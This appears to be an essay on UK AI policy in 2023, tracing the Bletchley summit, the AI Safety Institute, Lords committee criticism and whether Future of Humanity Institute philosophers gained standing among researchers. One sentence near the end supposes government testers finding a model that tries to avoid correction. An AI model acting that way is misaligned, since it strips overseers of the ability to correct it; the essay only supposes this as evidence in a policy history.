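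Researchers also had little to react to. AI was a minor subject at the UN meeting, and a computer scientist who did read the transcripts of the 2016 and 2017 hearings would have found FHI's witnesses more cautious than their reputation suggested.

By 2018, FHI staff seem to have considered that policy influence could earn them either respect or resentment from researchers. The governance team advertised its European Parliament talk alongside its conference talks, while the report for Finland had warned against alienating researchers. They had no good way to tell which effect their policy work was having.

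### The British government's turn to safety

Researchers could hardly have overlooked the change in British AI policy in 2023. In March the government published a white paper that presented AI mainly as an opportunity and left its regulation to existing bodies. In April it set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build up British capability and encourage the use of safe models. By late June Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had announced an international summit on AI safety, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was in charge of the taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park. The institute had about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade, while the taskforce's original work on AI in public services went back to the science department. The House of Lords Communications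 and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concluded that the government had moved from balancing innovation with risk to concentrating on safety.

*Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reports that, days before the summit, Sunak spoke of possible extinction and of humanity losing control of AI to a "superintelligence". Nobody had used that word when Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom gave evidence to Parliament.

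FHI's central idea had therefore reached the prime minister, but not necessarily through its philosophers. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as already in a panic when Sunak announced the summit in June. Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed their statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They signed it before the announcement, so the summit cannot explain why they were worried. If anything, famous researchers made it easier for a politician to repeat what FHI had been saying for years. FHI's earlier work may still have helped officials understand the warning, since the government's 2021 AI strategy had already mentioned the long-term risk.

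The people who set up the new bodies were not philosophers either. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped to design the taskforce in spring 2023. Hogarth described its staff to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When he arrived, the science department had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the minister. Eleven weeks later he had ten, with experience ranging from a doctorate to a professorship, although companies were offering such people ten times the pay. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

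Baroness Harding noticed that the board had no ethicist. She reminded Hogarth that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, and said he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Hogarth asked for patience and said he would announce more members, but added that some national security threats were urgent. FHI had itself proposed a Warnock-style commission seven years earlier, and the government now had a well-funded body working on FHI's main concern.

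### Objections from machine learning and computer science

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, testified at the same session. He told the peers he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about a lack of expertise in government, because Lawrence had been advising it for seven years. Part of that work was on the AI Council, an expert body the government had disbanded in July. Lawrence pointed out that the taskforce's £100 million was small beside the roughly £7 billion a year that Britain's main research funder spends. He was puzzled that a new £30 million centre for responsible AI had attracted so little attention, and wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the work on security threats.

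Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, resented the way government chose its experts because it had overlooked specialists it already had. He did not blame philosophers, and he warmly recommended one of them, Onora O'Neill. He called *A Question of Trust*, her series of BBC lectures, "the three most important lectures on AI that I have ever heard". The lectures were about trust in public life, and Lawrence thought everything she had said applied to AI. He was evidently willing to learn about AI from a philosopher who had never built a learning system, at least when the question was about people and institutions.

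Lawrence might have been harder to persuade about the behaviour of future machines. He disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it recalled a time when people hoped to solve every problem from first principles, through logic, whereas machine learning belonged to an empirical tradition. He was talking about older AI research, not FHI, but *Superintelligence* also argues largely from first principles. Someone who shares his view of the field therefore has a reason to be wary of the book, and an invitation from a government would not remove that reason.

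Wendy Hall, who had testified beside Bostrom in 2017, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023 that the government had focused narrowly on safety and security risks since what she called the "March pivot" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hall had sat on the AI Council but now learned about policy partly from the press. She thought that training and industry's adoption of AI were slipping, and she cared more about regulating facial recognition than about the risks of generative AI.

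Lord Lipsey suggested to Hall that even a remote chance of AI killing everyone might deserve attention, as a meteor strike would, because the harm would be so great. "It is not going to do that, for starters," Hall replied. FHI had made the same argument to officials in 2014, but Lipsey may not have taken it from FHI, since he named no source and people have applied the same reasoning to many other dangers.

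Hall traced the pivot to the stir over ChatGPT, the prime minister's reliance on OpenAI and other companies for advice, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Elon Musk's letter calling for a six-month pause. She thought Musk wanted the pause because he was starting his own company. Her explanation did not include FHI, although she had once shared a panel with its director. As a member of a disbanded council, she had an obvious reason to dislike the new arrangements, but she wanted to keep the taskforce and its existing remit, and to add a new council alongside it to hold the government to its wider strategy.

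### Companies, a movement or philosophers

Journalists were more interested in effective altruism, the movement behind the warnings, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters regard AI as one of the most important problems in the world. The headline of a September 2023 Politico article, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans", attributed the influence to people in California rather than Oxford. The Lords committee later cited the article for the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable systems.

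Byline Times (2023) questioned who was on the taskforce, what was motivating British strategy, and whether public money was going to private interests. It linked these questions to effective altruism and to the money the movement's supporters had accepted from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), campaigners said the people driving the movement were "Big Tech bigwigs" who had caused the harms the summit was ignoring. According to Computer Weekly, speakers at a Royal Society event in October also complained that existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms, and they blamed the government, some developers and the media.

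The broadest attack was Spiked's opinion column *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), which described followers of fringe ideologies as "weirdos" who had captured Westminster. It borrowed the label TESCREAL from Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. The label groups seven sets of ideas, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. It covers FHI's philosophers, since Ord helped to found effective altruism and the institute's blog gave rise to the rationalist forum LessWrong.

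Gebru helped coin the term, which shows that at least one prominent AI researcher objected to a whole school of thought that included FHI. But the term refers to a set of beliefs and the people who hold them, so it is not evidence that a hearing or a UN talk had lowered her opinion of anyone. A respectability effect would require politicians to listen first, but in *Spiked*'s account, billionaires' money bought the movement respectability and politicians listened afterwards. The column is openly hostile and has no evidence about what machine learning researchers thought.

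Criticism of effective altruism and longtermism outlasted FHI. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch accepted that long-term risks deserve attention but argued that both schools of thought have weaknesses when applied to AI's social and political effects. It thought they received far too large a share of resources because they suited Silicon Valley's ambitions. The group criticised both philosophers and companies, but attributed most of the power to the companies.

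These critics had different targets. Hall and Lawrence worried about large companies and about the priorities of a government that had stopped consulting them. Campaigners and journalists blamed companies, donors and effective altruists to varying degrees. FHI's philosophers were at most one part of the wider movement under attack, and none of these critics is known to have said that a particular appearance before politicians shaped their opinion of the philosophers.

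### The Lords report and the replies

The Lords committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and published its report in February 2024. Its specialist adviser was Wooldridge, whose judgement of general AI an earlier committee had relied on. The peers congratulated the government on the summit but said it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more help for British companies and universities, and more work on immediate dangers such as fraud, disinformation and discrimination.

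They also worried about regulatory capture, which happens when the rules come to serve an industry instead of the public. It can result from lobbying, or from officials depending on a small group of outsiders to understand a technology. The peers noted a concern that people with a narrow interest in catastrophic risk, who had often developed the models themselves, were dominating the debate. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, warned them that big AI businesses might use "speculative claims of AI risk" to shut out competitors. The firm had its own reasons for opposing regulation, but Lawrence had given the same committee a similar warning.

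The peers called fears about existential risk exaggerated. They thought it almost certain that no such disaster would happen within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. They cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought that existing systems were "meaningfully different" from anything that could threaten human existence. Again, an Oxford affiliation is a poor guide to someone's view of the danger. The peers also quoted Stuart Russell, who said that language models lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but could not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. Models now carry out long tasks on their own, so his point about planning is much less reassuring than it was.

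Although the peers accused ministers of thinking too much about safety, they took smaller catastrophes seriously. They defined these as events that might kill more than 1,000 people in Britain or cost tens of billions of pounds, and thought them possible but unlikely within three years. They wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, and told the government's new safety institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an account of how such a disaster could happen and what the warning signs would be.

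The peers cited Russell's evidence to support their doubts about the government's growing focus on making "AI systems safe" at the expense of innovation, and this use of it may have surprised him. When he contrasted making AI systems safe with making safe AI systems, he was arguing that developers should design for safety from the beginning because adding it afterwards does not work, which calls for more ambitious safety research.

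The report also asked the government to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the institute. The peers wanted the advisers to balance a preoccupation with catastrophe, so they probably did not have FHI in mind. In British policy, an "AI ethicist" more often means someone who works on discrimination or privacy. Even so, the peers did not think AI safety should be left only to engineers.

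The people criticised defended their priorities. Hogarth said he was dealing with security first and would turn to opportunities later, and that he had sold valuable shares to avoid conflicts of interest. The peers asked for more openness about such arrangements, but found no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the change in policy. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said he had closed the AI Council for the sake of agility, not because the government had lost interest in responsible innovation. He hoped to talk about safety and innovation with equal emphasis in future. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the rhetoric had changed more than the work had.

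A week after the summit, Clifford answered the critics before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, formerly the Science and Technology Committee. He rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks because far more powerful models were due within a year, and he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk. He agreed that AI's possible harms went well beyond catastrophe. His replies were all about money and priorities and did not defend philosophers, which fits the impression that the critics at Westminster were mainly concerned with people other than philosophers.

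### Scientists inside the government

The AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is the best place to look for standing gained through government work. In its first financial year, almost 87% of its £35.5 million was capital spending. That left under £5 million for salaries and administration, so it spent far more on things such as computing equipment than on people who write reports. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Bengio advises it.

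Companies have good reasons to deal with such a body. According to Clifford, nine leading developers agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing new models before release. He said companies could not adequately test for the worst dangers alone because they lacked the security services' knowledge of cyberattacks and biological weapons. The British institute also negotiated access on the condition that companies would not use its testers' questions to improve later models. These arrangements suggest that developers expected the examiners to be technically competent. However, a company may also cooperate because it is unwise to refuse a prime minister, so access alone cannot show how much its researchers respect the institute's work.

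Recruitment is somewhat better evidence. By September 2023 ten experienced researchers had joined the taskforce despite Hogarth's warning about pay. They may have wanted influence, public service or a break from company life, but they presumably did not expect the job to ruin their reputation among colleagues. Government had made AI safety a respectable technical career for at least some people, but that did not necessarily make FHI's philosophers respectable to researchers.

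The summit also produced what became the International AI Safety Report. Clifford told MPs that its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The 28 countries at Bletchley would nominate experts, mostly academics, to establish what scientists agreed on. He described persuading Bengio to chair the work as an achievement for Britain. The government was relying on the standing Bengio already had, and the appointment did not add to it. A less famous contributor might gain more from being appointed, but governments were looking for people who already had a scientific reputation.

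Some of FHI's former staff reached senior positions in government. Jade Leung helped to found and lead FHI's governance group, as GovAI's *Jade Leung* records, and then led governance work at OpenAI before becoming the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, reporting directly to him, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. In 2021, *Future Proof*, which she co-wrote, asked for £600,000 a year to monitor AI progress. The AI Security Institute does that and much else, with an average budget nearly a hundred times as large.

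Leung's group may also have influenced the government's vocabulary. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper on her GovAI page, uses the term "frontier AI" for highly capable models. Two months after it appeared, the government added "frontier" to the name of its taskforce. But the large AI companies had also begun to call their models "frontier" that summer, so officials could have picked up the word from them.

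Leung's success appears to have done little for FHI's reputation. Her AI Security Institute biography describes her as the prime minister's adviser and the former head of governance at OpenAI, and doesn't mention Oxford. A machine learning researcher who came to respect her through that institute's work would have no reason to think of Bostrom. Her expertise is also in policy rather than philosophy, so any credit that did reach FHI would go first to the governance team that left it in 2021.

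This work could make the philosophers' ideas more credible without raising the philosophers' own standing. If government scientists find that a model tries to avoid correction, that supports part of Bostrom's argument, whatever anyone thinks of him. It also gives politicians less reason to consult him, because they can ask the people who ran the test. FHI had always meant others to take over the subjects it developed, so its members could regard this as success.

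### What else happened in 2022 and 2023

Even a survey showing that researchers' opinion of FHI had changed in 2023 would be hard to interpret. Within about a year, several events gave researchers reasons unrelated to hearings or summits to think better or worse of FHI's philosophers.

| Date | Event | Likely effect on opinion of FHI's philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX collapses | Worse, through their links with effective altruism |
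| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Better, because very capable AI seems closer |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes his 1996 email with an apology | Worse, mainly for Bostrom |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google to speak freely, and leading scientists sign the extinction statement | Better for their argument, uncertain for them |
| June to November 2023 | Britain announces and holds the Bletchley summit | Unknown |

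ChatGPT is probably the most important of these, because every machine learning researcher could try it. It gave them new evidence about AI itself, so they could revise their view of the danger without revising their opinion of the people who had first described it. It probably had the same effect on people FHI already knew, such as Michael Osborne, who sounded far more alarmed in his evidence to MPs in 2023 than in 2016.

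Warnings by Hinton and Bengio could have helped the philosophers by showing that their fears were not absurd. They could also have made the philosophers less necessary, since researchers could now hear the argument from a Turing Award winner, which the studies of messengers suggest many would prefer.

The effect of the two scandals is harder to assess. By the end of 2023, *Byline Times* and *Spiked* had both connected Bankman-Fried's money with Westminster's new interest in AI safety. There is no comparable evidence that machine learning researchers made this connection, or that those who knew about Bostrom's email changed their minds about his work as well as his character. Many may already have dismissed the work, and others may have judged it separately from his character.

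A well-designed survey could have separated some of these influences. The email probably damaged Bostrom's reputation much more than Ord's, while FTX's collapse probably hurt both. If the summit changed opinions, the change was probably largest among researchers who had followed it closely. As far as is known, nobody asked the necessary questions at the time, and people's memories of what they thought in 2022 would now be a poor substitute.

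When Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in October 2023, conference authors expected machines to outperform people much sooner than they had in 2022. The Bletchley summit cannot have caused that change, because the leaders had not yet met, although months of official announcements might have contributed to it.
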